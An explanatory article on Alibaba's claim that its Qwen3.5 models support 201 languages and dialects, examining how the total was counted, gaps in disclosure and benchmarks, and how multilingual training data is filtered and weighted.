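# Qwen3.5's support for 201 languages and dialects

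## How a language model comes to handle a language

On 16 February 2026, the Chinese technology company Alibaba released Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the first model in its Qwen3.5 family. Alibaba (2026) reported that the family supports 201 languages and dialects, up from 119 for the previous generation, Qwen3.

Qwen3.5 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece based on everything before it. Its ability in a language such as Swedish or Swahili is stored in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training on text sets these numbers, and nobody enters grammar rules or dictionaries by hand.

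### Training, tokens and weights

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model is given the opening of a passage and predicts the next piece of text, and the training software shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct piece more probable. After training on enough English, a model given "The capital of Fiji is" will put most of its probability on "Suva". To do the same in Fijian, it needs Fijian text or a substitute for it.

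Alibaba has published little about how it trained Qwen3.5, but it did document the training of its predecessor, Qwen3. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes pretraining on about 36 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in 119 languages and dialects. The first stage used over 30 trillion tokens of general text. The second used about 5 trillion, with a larger share of science, code and reasoning, and the third used hundreds of billions from long documents.

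Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given "What is the capital of Fiji?", it may well continue with a second quiz question. Post-training turns it into a model that answers questions. For Qwen3, the team first trained the model on worked-out chains of reasoning and rewarded correct results in mathematics and coding, then mixed in ordinary instructions and rewarded good behaviour on a wider range of tasks. Base and post-trained scores are not interchangeable, and Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3.5*, gives them in separate tables.

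A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It usually keeps a common English word such as "water" as one token, but it might split a rarer one into "un", "translat" and "able". Qwen3's tokenizer has 151,669 entries (Qwen3.5's has about 250,000) and works on bytes, the units in which computers store characters. Where no multi-byte entry fits, it can use single bytes, so in principle it can handle any script. This is inefficient, though, because one Hindi letter takes three bytes in the standard encoding and can therefore take up to three tokens.

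Qwen3.5 has open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, put the largest model at 807 gigabytes. Open weights let outsiders test the model and examine its tokenizer. But Alibaba has not disclosed the training data, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*, so people outside the company can't look up how much Fijian it contains.

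### Reading the model names

The name Qwen3.5-397B-A17B refers to the model's 397 billion parameters and the 17 billion, or about 4 percent, that are active for any one token. The model uses a design called a mixture of experts. According to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, each mixture-of-experts layer holds 512 small sub-networks, the "experts". For every token, the model picks ten of them and adds one that always runs. The total parameter count is a rough guide to how much the model can store, while the active count is a better guide to how much computation it needs to run.

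Seven smaller models followed, and many outside tests use them because they fit on ordinary hardware. According to its release notes (Qwen, 2026), Qwen released 122B-A10B, 35B-A3B and 27B on 24 February, and 9B, 4B, 2B and 0.8B on 2 March. Models without an "A" in their names are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. All eight models have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba also sells access to hosted versions, including Qwen3.5-Plus, which corresponds to the 397B model with a longer input limit and built-in tools, and the cheaper Qwen3.5-Flash. It has since released later generations, including Qwen4-Max in November 2026.

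The release notes list support for 201 languages as a feature of Qwen3.5 in general, so the same number applies to the 0.8B model and to one about 500 times its size. A good result from the largest model is weak evidence of how well the smallest will do.

### Languages with little text

A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on. It can still have tens of millions of speakers if most of them write online in another language. There is no agreed cut-off. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a translation project at Meta, sorts languages by how much parallel text they have, meaning passages, mostly single sentences, paired with a translation. Languages with more than 50 million pairs are high-resource, those with more than 1 million are mid-resource, and those with at least 40,000, roughly a Bible plus one other source, are low-resource. Languages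 with fewer are "extremely low" or "zero". These thresholds suit translation systems, but a chat model learns mostly from unpaired text, so they are only a rough guide to how much text Qwen3.5 had for each language.

Speakers are also spread unevenly across languages. Alastruey and colleagues cite estimates that slightly less than half of humanity has one of 20 languages as a mother tongue, and that 88 percent of people use one of the 200 most common languages as a first or second language. A model that worked well in those 200 would reach most people but leave out most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

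Translation quality in the Meta project generally rose with the amount of parallel text, but some languages with fewer than 1,000 pairs did as well as languages with far more. After inspecting these cases, the team suspected that the languages closely resemble a high-resource language and benefit from what the model learned from it. This use of skill learned in one language to handle another is called cross-lingual transfer.

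Skills transfer strongly between languages, but the low-resource languages that most need this transfer seem to benefit least from it. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) compared two ways of post-training Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on mathematics and on calling software functions. One included the tested language in the training mix, and the other used only other languages. For high-resource languages, the two methods produced nearly equal results. For low-resource languages, models often did better when the mix included the tested language, and the difference was clearest in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

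A model can also learn a language from text included in its training data by accident. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found foreign text in training collections that were treated as English. It made up less than 1 percent of the data but still amounted to hundreds of millions of tokens, and a model's performance in a language tracked how much of that language the data contained. Training collections are now larger, and 0.01 percent of Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would be 3.6 billion tokens.

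Stray text is probably not the whole explanation. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) examined models that had each trained on a single language and found that their internal representations still lined up across languages. An audit of the training text found roughly 1 megabyte of stray English in every 1,000, too little to account for the effect. The argument is weaker for low-resource languages, whose text was dirtier, with 1.54 percent English in the Swahili sample. If this holds up, different languages lead models to form similar internal maps of meaning, and a small amount of text in a new language may be enough to connect it to an existing map.

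### Four things "support" can mean

A developer that lists a language as supported might mean only that the training data included some text in it. The developer might also mean that the model can recognise the language and distinguish it from similar languages, that it understands the language well enough to respond correctly to what a text says, or that it writes the language well enough to satisfy a native speaker. In practice, a model often meets some of these standards but not others.

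Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out which languages it covers. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, asked the 397B Qwen3.5 model this question in 20 English wordings. Seven languages appeared in every answer and 41 in at least one, far fewer than 201. The researchers then had the model write a sentence in each language it had named, and an automatic language identifier confirmed 35 of the 41. Given short texts in those 35 languages, the model returned the correct language code only 56 percent of the time. Some of those errors may be due to the prompt requiring two-letter codes, which many smaller languages lack.

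In the same experiments, the model answered "no" when asked whether it could write or speak Asturian, a language of northern Spain, but then correctly translated an Asturian sentence into English. Reading Asturian and writing it are different skills, so these responses need not conflict, although Mukherjee and colleagues class them as a contradiction. They draw much the same distinction themselves for Mirandese, a small language of Portugal, saying that a model with excellent Spanish and Portuguese might follow an instruction in Mirandese and still write it badly.

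How well a model understands text varies by language. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the same evidence in English and in 16 other languages and compared how closely their answers matched the expected ones. All five scored higher with the English evidence, by an average of 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap was generally wider for languages with fewer digital resources. The model with the best English score, Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.489, also had the widest gap, so a high English score does not guarantee similar performance in other languages.

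Writing a language is usually harder for a model than reading it. Alastruey and colleagues tested translation from English into 1,560 languages, using the Bible as the reference text, and found that many general models could interpret languages they could not produce in any recognisable form. Meta's system manages non-trivial translation from 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a mechanism for this gap, based on experiments that decoded models' middle layers and often found a word with the right meaning there, but not in the target language. The later layers converted the word for well-supported languages but failed to do so for low-resource ones such as Marathi, so the correct answer was missing from the output.

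Whether users run into a model's weakness at writing a language or at understanding it depends on the task. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) traced most of the gap between languages on reasoning problems to models misunderstanding the question. This fits well enough with the earlier finding about writing, since the answer to a mathematics problem can be a single number, whereas a translation into Marathi has to be written entirely in Marathi.

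### Where one language ends and another begins

Any total also depends on what counts as one language. Alastruey and colleagues note that there is no strict scientific definition. They use ISO 639-3, an international standard that assigns three-letter codes to languages, but acknowledge that the codes are disputed and don't always match how speakers see their own language. They count each combination of language and script separately, so Mandarin in simplified characters and Mandarin in traditional characters are two entries, where another developer might count one.

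Dialects make languages even harder to count. Arabic can be a single entry or a long list of regional varieties, and training text in one variety is often labeled only as Arabic. Language identification software also has trouble with these boundaries. When Mukherjee and colleagues tested their language identifier on reference samples from 201 languages, it returned exactly the expected code 81.4 percent of the time. An initial review of the mismatches found about 13 languages where the identifier and the reference samples differed only in where they drew the dialect or script boundary. A developer could in principle raise its total by splitting existing entries without adding any new text, so two totals are comparable only if they follow the same counting rule.

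### Translated and native benchmarks

Claims about quality rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. A translated benchmark is written in one language, usually English, and then translated into others. For example, MMMLU translates MMLU, a large English multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects. A native benchmark is originally written in the language it measures. INCLUDE, for instance, collects exam questions from local sources. Alibaba reports results on both MMMLU and INCLUDE.

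Translating a test gives every language the same questions, so scores can be compared, but the translation may be bad. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, checked samples from a dozen Icelandic tests by hand. They found no valid item among 250 from the machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Fewer than a tenth of the sampled items from Icelandic MMLU were sound, though that sample had only 28 items and the raters often disagreed. The sample from WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted to Iceland, had no severely flawed items. Supposedly human translations can also contain errors, as in Belebele, a reading test, where one question about countries offers *kalkúnn*, the Icelandic word for the bird, instead of the country Turkey.

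Even a carefully translated test still has foreign content. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), a review, notes that tests grounded in local culture give substantially different results from translated ones. The size of the difference depends on the subject. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues ran 29 models on translated MMLU and on native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages, then compared the rankings. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, agreement was 0.89 for exams that share a curriculum with MMLU and 0.51 for facts about Sweden.

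Strong models do well on nearly everything, which inflates such agreement. So Thellmann and colleagues also measured how much the translated score explains beyond a model's size and its reading ability in the language. For Skolprov, a set of Swedish university-entrance and professional exams, it explained a further 12.8 percent of the variation between models (with a wide margin, from about 4 to 25 percent). For the test of facts about Sweden, it added nothing statistically detectable. That test was also the only one with free-form answers, so its format may partly explain the result, along with its content.

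Native tests also have limitations. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) objects that they mostly use multiple choice, which doesn't test whether a model can write a decent paragraph. INCLUDE's questions differ between languages, so a lower score in Estonian than in Lithuanian may only mean that the Estonian questions were harder. Native tests are also expensive, and *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) observes that the communities that most need them are the least likely to have the means to build them.

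## What Alibaba announced and how the languages were counted

### The wording of the claim

In its press release of 16 February, Alibaba wrote that the 201 languages and dialects include "additional low-resource languages such as Hawaiian, Fijian, and Niger-Congo languages". Niger-Congo is a family of well over a thousand languages spoken across most of sub-Saharan Africa, including Swahili, Yoruba, Igbo and Zulu. It is unclear from the phrase which of them Alibaba added, or how many.

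In its launch post, Alibaba Cloud gives the same two totals, 119 and 201, and promises "broader accessibility and enhanced support" without naming any languages. Qwen went further on the model card, writing that the expansion enables worldwide deployment with "nuanced cultural and regional understanding". This claim about quality is hard to reconcile with the evidence on the same card, where the largest number of languages stated for any single test is 55.

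None of these documents explains what a language needed to qualify as supported. Qwen3's launch post gives 119 as both the number of languages the models support and the number in the pretraining data, so "supported" seems to have meant that the training text included the language. The Qwen3.5 post reports the growth to 201 in its passage on pretraining, so the new total probably counts languages in the training data too. That is the weakest of the possible meanings of support. The amount of text required is unknown, so a language with a few thousand web pages might count the same as one with billions.

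*Our Approach*, a later page on Alibaba's corporate website, is even less precise, crediting the Qwen3.5 family with 201 "languages" and leaving out the dialects. It gives Swahili, Khmer, Lao, Nepali, Telugu, Bengali and Urdu as examples of inclusiveness. Qwen3 already covered all seven, so they don't show what the expansion added.

### From 29 to 119 to 201

Qwen2.5, the generation before Qwen3, supported 29 languages, according to the Qwen3 technical report. When Alibaba launched Qwen3 in April 2025, it announced support for 119 languages and dialects, along with "leading performance in translation and multilingual instruction-following". That was an increase of 90, which roughly quadrupled the total. Qwen3.5 added another 82, a 69 percent increase, to reach 201.

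Some press reports give a different count for the previous generation. Verdict wrote that Qwen3.5 supports 201 languages and dialects "compared with 82 in the previous iteration", and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Alibaba's Latest Open-Weight Qwen3.5 Enters a Crowded Field* also gave 82. This figure contradicts Alibaba's announcements for both generations and the list of languages that Qwen published for Qwen3.

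Someone probably mistook the number of languages added (201 minus 119, or 82) for the old total. This is an inference, as neither outlet says where its number came from, and both may have copied it from an earlier report. The mistake was in circulation by the day of the release, when S5 Labs published *Alibaba's Qwen 3.5* (2026), a company blog post that has "up from 82 in Qwen 3". With 82 as the base, Qwen3.5 would have increased its coverage by 145 percent, about twice the real increase.

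### What Qwen3's list counted

The list in Qwen's Qwen3 post arranges the languages by family. Its entries break down as follows.

| Family, as Qwen labelled it | Entries | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Indo-European | 67 | English, Russian, Hindi, Asturian, Faroese |
| Austronesian | 12 | Indonesian, Tagalog, Javanese |
| Afro-Asiatic | 10 | Eight varieties of Arabic, Hebrew, Maltese |
| Turkic | 6 | Turkish, Kazakh, Tatar |
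| Sino-Tibetan | 4 | Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Cantonese, Burmese |
| Dravidian | 4 | Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam |
| Uralic | 3 | Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian |
| Tai-Kadai | 2 | Thai, Lao |
| Austroasiatic | 2 | Vietnamese, Khmer |
| Other | 9 | Japanese, Korean, Georgian, Swahili |

These add up to 119 only if each variety of Arabic and each form of Chinese counts separately. The Arabic entries are Standard, Najdi, Levantine, Egyptian, Moroccan, Mesopotamian, Ta'izzi-Adeni and Tunisian. The Chinese entries are Simplified and Traditional, which are sets of characters, and Cantonese, which is a different spoken variety. Counting Arabic and Chinese once each would bring the total to 110.

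Merging three more groups would bring the total down to 105. Norwegian appears twice, as its two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. Many linguists treat Persian, Dari and Tajik as varieties of one language, and Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian as varieties of another.

That wouldn't make 105 the correct answer, because there is a good case for listing varieties of Arabic separately. A Moroccan and an Iraqi who each speak only their home variety may struggle to understand each other. "Languages and dialects" is an accurate label for the result, but the choice matters when comparing totals. ISO 639-3 has more than two dozen codes for varieties of Arabic, so Alibaba could have drawn a fair number of its 82 additions from them, though there is no evidence that it did.

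Qwen3's list also had gaps. More than half of its languages are Indo-European, including small regional European languages such as Friulian, Ligurian and Silesian, but Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic, each with tens of millions of speakers, are missing. Swahili, which Qwen filed under "Other", is the only Niger-Congo language on the list. All 12 Austronesian entries are Southeast Asian languages, so Qwen3.5's addition of Hawaiian and Fijian extends that family's coverage into the Pacific. The additions Alibaba named, at least, are in areas where Qwen3 had little or no coverage.

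Russian was already on the Qwen3 list, as were Tatar and Bashkir, two Turkic languages spoken in Russia. The rise from 119 to 201 languages and dialects therefore doesn't show whether Qwen3.5 handles these three any better.

### The missing list of 201

No equivalent list appears in the Qwen3.5 press release, Alibaba Cloud's copy of the launch post, the model card's highlights or the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. In March 2026, Alibaba Cloud still described the user guide on the GitHub page as "coming soon".

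A complete list may still exist. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a related model that also takes in and produces speech. A table in the report gives the number of text languages as 201 and refers readers to "Qwen3.5" for the complete list. "Qwen3.5" could mean the original launch post on Qwen's website, or a document that Alibaba had planned but not yet published.

Without the list, nobody outside the company can tell which entries are new. The total rose by 82, but if Alibaba dropped or merged any old entries, it must have added more than 82 new ones. Outsiders also cannot check whether the two totals follow the same counting rule, or what share of the additions are dialects of languages that Qwen3 already covered.

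The missing list also makes the expansion hard to test. The obvious method is to compare Qwen3 with Qwen3.5 on a random sample of the newly added languages, but testers can't draw that sample without a list. A poor result in Quechua, for example, could mean either that the model fails in a supported language or that Alibaba never claimed to support Quechua. Asking the model which languages it supports doesn't solve the problem, because its answers to Mukherjee and colleagues left out most of the 201.

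The Omni report allows a partial reconstruction of the additions, because it lists the languages in which that model can recognise speech. Seven of them are absent from Qwen3's text list: Esperanto, Interlingua, Kyrgyz, Lingala, Māori, Mongolian and Uyghur. These seven are probably among the additions, because recognising speech in a language normally means writing it down in that language, and the Qwen team started the language part of Omni from Qwen3.5's parameters. However, Omni had further training and may have picked up some of them there. Lingala, spoken mainly in the two Congos, would be one of the unnamed "Niger-Congo languages". Esperanto and Interlingua are invented languages, so the total is not a count of communities that gained access.

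Together with Hawaiian and Fijian, that makes nine languages. The other 73 or so are still unidentified.

### Speech has separate totals

The number 201 applies to text only. For speech, the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives 113 languages and dialects that the model can recognise and 36 that it can speak.

Chinese dialects make up a large part of the speech totals. The total of 113 consists of 74 languages and 39 Chinese dialects, including those of individual cities such as Tianjin and Wuhan. The total of 36 consists of 29 languages and 7 Chinese dialects, and none of the 29 languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa.

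The counting rules also differ between lists. Arabic has eight entries in Qwen3's text list but only one among the 74 speech languages. Cantonese appears three times in the speech-recognition list, once as a language and twice as a dialect (of Guangdong and of Hong Kong), but only as a dialect in the speech-output list. Norwegian counts twice for recognition and once for output. The number of text languages without speech recognition is probably higher than the 88 left by subtracting 113 from 201, because few of the 39 Chinese dialects are likely to have their own entries in the text list.

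Even a published list may be incomplete. Gujarati, an Indian language with more than 50 million speakers, is missing from the list of 74, although the Qwen team included it among the 59 languages in its speech-translation tests. The omission may be an oversight.

The report's abstract gives yet another number, describing understanding and speech generation "across 10 languages with human-like emotional nuance", while the introduction and the table both give 113 and 36. The 10 may refer to a smaller group of languages with especially expressive speech, or it may be left over from an earlier model. A related product, the Omni-based interpreting model Qwen3.5-LiveTranslate-Flash, offers some support for the second explanation. According to Alibaba Cloud, its predecessor could produce speech in 10 languages and the new version can do so in 29, the same number as Omni without the Chinese dialects.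 Either way, the table is the better source because it names the languages.

LiveTranslate accepts speech in 60 languages, 14 fewer than the 74 on Omni's list. There was a similar gap in the previous generation. MultiLingual's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3 Models for Open-Source AI in Coding, Reasoning, and Translation* reported that Qwen-MT, a translation system built on Qwen3, supports 92 languages and dialects, compared with 119 for Qwen3 itself. In both cases Alibaba listed fewer languages for a specialized product than for the general model it was built on. This could reflect demand or the cost of testing, or the totals for general models could include languages in which Alibaba wouldn't sell a translation service.

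Training data for speech is more concentrated than the language totals suggest. The Qwen team trained the component that processes sound on 40 million hours of audio paired with text, of which 35 percent was Chinese, 35 percent was English, and 30 percent was all other languages combined. There is no such breakdown for Qwen3.5's training text, so it's unclear whether that data is as lopsided across the 201 languages.

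### What Alibaba gave as the cause

Alibaba Cloud's launch post mentions both stricter data filtering and wider language coverage in its account of pretraining, but doesn't connect them. Under the label "Power", it describes training on far more visual and text tokens than Qwen3 had, with enriched Chinese, English, multilingual, scientific and reasoning data "under stricter filtering". Alibaba Cloud credits this training with making Qwen3.5 match Qwen3-Max-Base, an older model with more than a trillion parameters. The growth from 119 to 201 languages and dialects appears two paragraphs later, under "Versatility", beside the larger vocabulary.

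The post comes closest to explaining the wider coverage when it mentions enriched multilingual data. More text in more languages would be the usual way to extend coverage. Filtering could help or hurt, since a strict filter can remove text from languages that have little of it. The post doesn't state how much multilingual text was used, where it came from or how it was divided among languages.

News coverage mostly kept to this. The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5 signals that China's open-weight model race...* reports the additional data and stricter filtering in one paragraph and the language growth in the next, without linking them causally. Digital Watch's *Qwen3.5 debuts with hybrid architecture and expanded multimodal capabilities* comes closer to an explanation by describing the expansion as "supported by" the 250,000-token vocabulary. This goes slightly beyond the launch post, where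 the claimed benefit of the vocabulary is faster processing in most languages. A larger vocabulary can reduce the computation needed to process a language, but the model still has to learn the language from text.

Post-training is an even less likely cause. Alibaba Cloud attributes the gains from that stage mainly to a wider and harder range of reinforcement learning tasks, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good results. Its examples involve using tools and completing multi-step jobs. It does not mention post-training in the newly added languages, so a model may have read Fijian during pretraining but had little or no practice at following instructions in it.

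### What later Qwen models claim

Alibaba has released three more generations of Qwen since February and has given language coverage less prominence in its publications about them. Qwen (2026) introduced the first open-weight Qwen3.6 model in April, emphasising stability, practical usefulness and a better experience for programmers. Qwen3.7 followed in May and June, and Qwen3.8 in August. It is unclear whether Alibaba kept the total of 201 for these generations.

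The same goes for Qwen4. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, a short news item on the November launch of Qwen4-Max, covers the model's 2.4 trillion parameters, visual abilities, million-token input limit and progress in programming and agent tasks, but doesn't give a number of languages. On 4 December, Alibaba released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) draws on the model card and doesn't give a number either, though the article is short and may have left out a figure that the card includes.

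For now, 201 is the most recent total with a clear source, and Alibaba has tied it specifically to Qwen3.5. Later models may not cover the same languages equally well, because a developer can change the mix of training data with each generation. Coverage will also be harder to check in the new flagship, Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba is keeping its weights closed, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Outsiders can send it Fijian sentences through the paid service, but they can't download and examine it as they can Qwen3.5.

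## How training data is chosen for many languages

### What Alibaba has disclosed

In its launch post, Alibaba Cloud wrote only a few sentences about Qwen3.5's training data and did not give the total amount of text. The closest it came was to say that its training system runs stably up to "tens of trillions of tokens".

The "upcoming technical report" promised in the post doesn't seem to have appeared. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) cites a technical report for Qwen3 but only the February post for Qwen3.5. This evidence is indirect, and the paper lists the post as last accessed in July. The related speech model did get a report in April, the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*. It breaks down roughly 4 trillion tokens of further training by medium, including 0.92 trillion of text and 1.99 trillion of audio, but not by language.

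Qwen3's training method is the best available evidence of how Alibaba trained Qwen3.5. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the team collected twice as many tokens as for Qwen2.5. For some of the new text, the team used one model to extract text from PDF-like documents and another to clean it up, which produced trillions of tokens. The team also used Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens of synthetic text, including textbooks, questions with answers, and code.

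The report doesn't list the languages of the synthetic text. Qwen2.5 supported only 29 languages, so it probably wrote poorly in most of the 90 that Qwen3 added. Alibaba could have used Qwen3 to generate text for Qwen3.5, but Qwen3 would probably have written poorly in most of the 82 languages that Qwen3.5 added.

The Qwen3 team also built a system that labels individual documents by educational value, field, domain and safety, and applied it to more than 30 trillion tokens. The team used these labels to choose the training mix document by document, whereas developers often set it by source, such as Wikipedia or code sites. They tested mixtures on small proxy models before training the large ones. This method favours whatever the tests of the small models measure. If those tests were mostly in English and Chinese, the best-scoring mixture could contain almost no Fijian. The Qwen3 report's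 section on data doesn't name the tests or give any language's share of the mixture.

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores AI developers on what they disclose. Its *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which relies mainly on the Qwen3 report, gives Alibaba 3 points out of 16 for disclosing where its data came from, how it processed the data and how much it used. Alibaba earned the points for disclosing the sources of its synthetic data, the purpose of that data and the total size of its data. It got zero for public datasets, web crawling, licensed data and processing methods. The assessors note that Alibaba appears to have licensing deals that its documentation doesn't mention, for example with the state broadcaster China Media Group.

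Some developers disclose much more. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, states that multilingual text makes up roughly 7 percent of the pretraining mixture. This text covers 17 languages, and the paper lists the sources and the number of available tokens for each. A similar table for Qwen3.5 would answer most of the open questions about its 201 languages.

### From web pages to training text

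Alibaba hasn't published its pipeline, so a public one is the best guide to how this work is done. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe in *FineWeb2* how they turned 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 20 terabytes of text in more than 1,000 languages. They left out English because their earlier dataset, FineWeb, already covered it.

They tested their choices on nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. For each step and each language, they trained two models of 1.46 billion parameters that differed only in whether their data had gone through that step. They trained each model on a single language, so data in one language couldn't improve the results in another.

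After extracting the text and blocking adult sites, the pipeline identifies the language of each page. A small, fast program uses sequences of characters to assign a language and a confidence score. Penedo and colleagues chose GlotLID, which recognises 1,880 languages, over an older program that recognises 176. If the program has no label for a page's language, the pipeline either discards the page or puts it in another language's collection. Models trained on GlotLID's selections performed better in the higher-resource languages but slightly worse in the lower-resource ones. The team accepted this to cover more languages.

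Deduplication comes next, because many web pages are copies of others. The software compares runs of five words to find clusters of nearly identical pages, and keeps one page from each cluster. The effect varied a lot between languages, with no clear relation to how much text a language had.

Quality filters then apply crude rules to remove pages that look like junk. A page might fail because it repeats the same words too often, too few of its lines end in punctuation, or it contains fewer than two of the language's most common words.

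The team also used the number of discarded copies of each page to decide which pages to repeat. Pages that had appeared only once or a very large number of times failed the quality filters more often than pages in between. The pipeline therefore repeats pages with the copy counts that passed the filters most often, up to ten times each, which generally improved the models.

Models trained on the finished dataset beat those trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages. Five of the 14 had not been used to design the pipeline. In some languages, models trained on a dataset built by specialists in that language did better.

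### How filtering can hurt a low-resource language

Language identification can remove much of a low-resource language's text. Many pipelines use one confidence threshold for every language. mC4, an older multilingual dataset, kept only pages with a score above 0.7. When Penedo and colleagues tried different thresholds, Arabic and Russian did best with one above 0.8, but Swahili did best at around 0.3. Even that low threshold removed almost 65 percent of the pages labelled as Swahili. A threshold of 0.7 would have removed more, including text that improved the model.

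A language identifier can give low confidence scores to good text if the language has a close relative. The team therefore set each language's threshold at one standard deviation below its median confidence score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9.

Quality rules tuned on English cause similar trouble. Words are shorter on average in Chinese than in English and longer in German, so a limit on average word length that suits English can reject normal writing in other languages. To find a better approach, the team trained 207 models on data filtered in different ways, including with the English thresholds unchanged. For each of the three groups of rules, a method that adapted the thresholds to the language gave the best results. Some combinations of method and rules removed more than three quarters of the data, and the team rejected those without training on them.

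Loose filtering also causes problems, because mislabeled pages from a big language can outnumber the real pages in a small one. Suppose the web has a billion pages in Spanish and 10,000 in Asturian, and the identifier mislabels one Spanish page in 10,000 as Asturian. The "Asturian" collection then has 100,000 Spanish pages and at most 10,000 real ones, so it is more than 90 percent Spanish. Penedo and colleagues found contamination above 90 percent in some real cases. They estimated that it exceeded 10 percent in about a third of some 1,900 languages.

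To fix this, they listed words that are common in one language and rare in the others, and dropped pages that contained none of them. This removed too many pages in some languages, such as English-based pidgins, so they restored pages whose web addresses pointed to the right language or country. In a manual check of three lower-resource languages, the share of correctly labelled pages rose by almost 30 percent in some cases.

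Little text is left for most languages after this process. FineWeb2 has 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 474 have more than 1,000 documents and only 203 have at least 10,000. The last number is close to Qwen3.5's 201, which may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a developer relying on the public web would start to run short of text at about that point. The text is also narrow, since more than half the documents in 70 percent of the 1,868 collections come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model trained on such a collection may handle scripture and encyclopedia entries passably but struggle with text messages.

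The effect of Alibaba's "stricter filtering" on low-resource languages therefore depends on whether it adjusted its filters for each language, and it hasn't said.

### Dividing the training among languages

Even after filtering, English has thousands of times more text than most languages. If a model trains on everything in proportion, it will hardly ever see the small ones. Developers therefore often give them extra weight. A common formula, set out in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), makes a language's share proportional to its token count raised to a power:

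share of language i = n_i^α / (n_1^α + n_2^α + … + n_k^α)

Here n_i is the number of tokens available in language i, k is the number of languages, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. When α = 1, each language's share matches its proportion of the available text, and when α = 0, all languages get equal shares. Many papers instead use a "temperature" τ = 1/α.

If three languages have 1,000 billion, 10 billion and 0.1 billion tokens of text, a training run of 1,010 billion tokens is about one pass through all of it.

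| Text available | Share at α = 1 | Share at α = 0.3 | Passes through the text at α = 0.3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 billion tokens | 99% | 76% | 0.8 |
| 10 billion tokens | 1% | 19% | 19 |
| 0.1 billion tokens | 0.01% | 5% | 485 |

At α = 0.3, the smallest language gets nearly 500 times the share it would get at α = 1. It has only 0.1 billion tokens of text, so the model trains on the same tokens about 485 times. The model never trains on about a quarter of the text in the largest language.

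Repeating the same training text helps less with each pass. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) count the first pass in full and discount later ones exponentially. In their formula, the value of all repeats combined can't exceed U/r, where U is the number of unique tokens and r is a discount rate that depends on model size. They tested this on a model trained on 200 languages for 68.7 billion tokens. Accounting for repetition cut their prediction error from 0.316 to 0.173. Without that adjustment, the worst errors were in languages whose text had repeated many times.

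Earlier research found that a few passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text. Keeping the smallest language in the example to about four passes would require an α of about 0.85, which would reduce its share to only 0.04 percent. A lower α would give it a larger share but repeat its text more often.

Another method, UniMax, directly limits how many times a language's data can be repeated. It gives each small language as many tokens as the limit allows and splits the rest of the budget evenly among the others. With a limit of four passes over the data, the three languages above would get about 970 billion, 40 billion and 0.4 billion tokens.

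Developers have chosen quite different settings. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of tokenizers for Southeast Asian languages, used a mild temperature of 1.21 (an α of about 0.83), which lowered English from 94.3 to 89.7 percent of the mix. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compared temperatures of 1.43 and 3.33 (α of about 0.7 and 0.3) for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At the higher temperature, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, improved from 3.55 to 3.22 for the low-resource language but worsened for all the high-resource languages, in one case from 7.47 to 8.42. The team cared more about the high-resource languages, so it decided against the extra weighting.

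Improving the quality of the text may also matter more than changing the balance of languages. *MiniLingua* (2025) reports that, in the last stage of training a small model for European languages, raising the share of high-quality data without changing the balance of languages gave the best result.

Alibaba hasn't published an α for either Qwen3 or Qwen3.5. It may not have one, since the Qwen3 team chose its mixture document by document. The resulting share of each language is also unknown.

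### What it costs to add languages

A model has limited capacity, so adding languages might make it worse at the ones it already handles. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Cross-lingual transfer, in which training on one language improves performance in another, can offset it. Whether adding languages helps or hurts overall depends on which effect is stronger.

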